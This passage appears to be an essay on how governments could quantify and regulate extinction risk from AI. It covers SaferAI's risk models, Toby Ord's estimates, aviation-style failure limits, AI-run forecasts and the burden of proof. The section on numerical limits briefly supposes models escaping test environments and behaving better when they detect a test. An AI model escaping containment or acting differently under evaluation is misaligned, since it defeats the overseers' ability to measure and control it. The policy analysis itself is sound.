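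Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that are worthwhile even if the risk from AI is negligible. They have since pointed to better pandemic preparation as an example, which a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2019 would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. This approach is sensible, but if the risk is 10%, a government that adopts only such measures will miss others that would also have been worth their cost.

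### Ranking the dangers

A government that knew the correct probability of extinction from AI would still not know which safeguard to fund. Writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether customers would want it in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. He suspects that people who exchange p(doom) estimates may likewise be avoiding more useful conversations.

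*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, proposes modeling each route to harm separately, much as in the earlier example of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Such models can be used to find bottlenecks. In a hypothetical attack with three steps, the chances of success are 50%, 50% and 1%. An AI model that made the first step certain would double the risk, while one that raised the last step to 10% would multiply it by ten. A government could therefore concentrate on the last step without knowing how many people will attempt the attack.

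Like the NRC's 1979 rule on relative use, this approach assumes that errors affect both sides of a comparison equally. That is probably true when comparing two cyberattacks, but probably not when comparing cyberattacks with loss of control, because there are records only of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harms caused by AI with which to check their models.

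Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and wrote that any of these could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. Errors of that size would not change which of the three is largest. If the AI estimate is three times too high and the others three times too low, the AI risk is still about 11 times as large as either of the other two. With tenfold errors in the same directions, the three risks would be equal. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA thought a factor of 3 sounded surprisingly precise for this subject. He was also unsure whether Ord's 1 in 10 included deliberate misuse of AI, or only systems that pursue the wrong goals. He added that the largest risk is not automatically the best one to work on, since it may be harder to reduce or already get more attention.

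### Numerical limits

Aviation regulators go further and set an absolute limit. According to Murray and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a failure is rarer than one in a billion hours, a manufacturer would have to test a new aircraft for about 3 billion hours without that failure, which is longer than any manufacturer can test. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, much as reactor analysts do. Airlines then fly the aircraft for millions of hours, and investigators look for whatever the calculation missed.

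Regulators setting a limit on extinction risk from AI would have no failure rates for the parts of a model's reasoning, and they could not learn from an extinction after it happened. It is also unclear what the limit should apply to. Suppose a government limited the total risk from AI to 1 in 1 million per year, or 8,000 expected deaths a year. If it divided this allowance equally among 100 models in use, each could contribute 1 in 100 million per year. Nobody could tell whether a model met that limit, and a company that released ten versions of one model might claim ten shares.

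Limits on smaller failures would be easier to enforce. If a regulator allowed no more than one escape from a test environment in 10,000 runs, a developer could support its claim of compliance by completing 30,000 runs without an escape. This would be good evidence only if the runs resembled real use and the model did not behave better because it detected a test.

Forecasts of smaller disasters could also help. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts for smaller disasters, but these forecasts will be informative about larger disasters only where the causes are the same.

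### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish the probability, policy depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away freedom. Under a licensing system, the burden would be on the developer, as it is for someone who wants to open a nuclear plant.

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers starts from the principle of public justification. A reasonable citizen can reject a company's belief that AI won't kill everyone, just as they can reject the belief that it will, yet the company's decision to build the system exposes them to the risk. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, though sceptical of extinction forecasts, told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. She compared them to the public before the 2008 financial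 crisis, when bankers were gambling with other people's lives more than their own.

For ordinary software, Narayanan and Kapoor's rule seems better, because requiring proof that every product is safe would stop a lot of harmless work. The rule is much less convincing for a company that is trying to build something too capable for its own staff to control. Governments could shift the burden of proof gradually as models become more capable, but they would then need tests that reliably show when a model is capable enough to justify each change.

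Regulators would also have to say how strong the proof must be. Murray and colleagues note that a safety case can give high confidence in its conclusion only if confidence in every supporting claim is extremely high. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is false. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000, each claim would need a 99.99% chance of being true, and AI developers have no tests that could justify such a figure. Requiring it would in effect ban the most capable models, but asking only for a "strong" case would let the developer decide what "strong" means.
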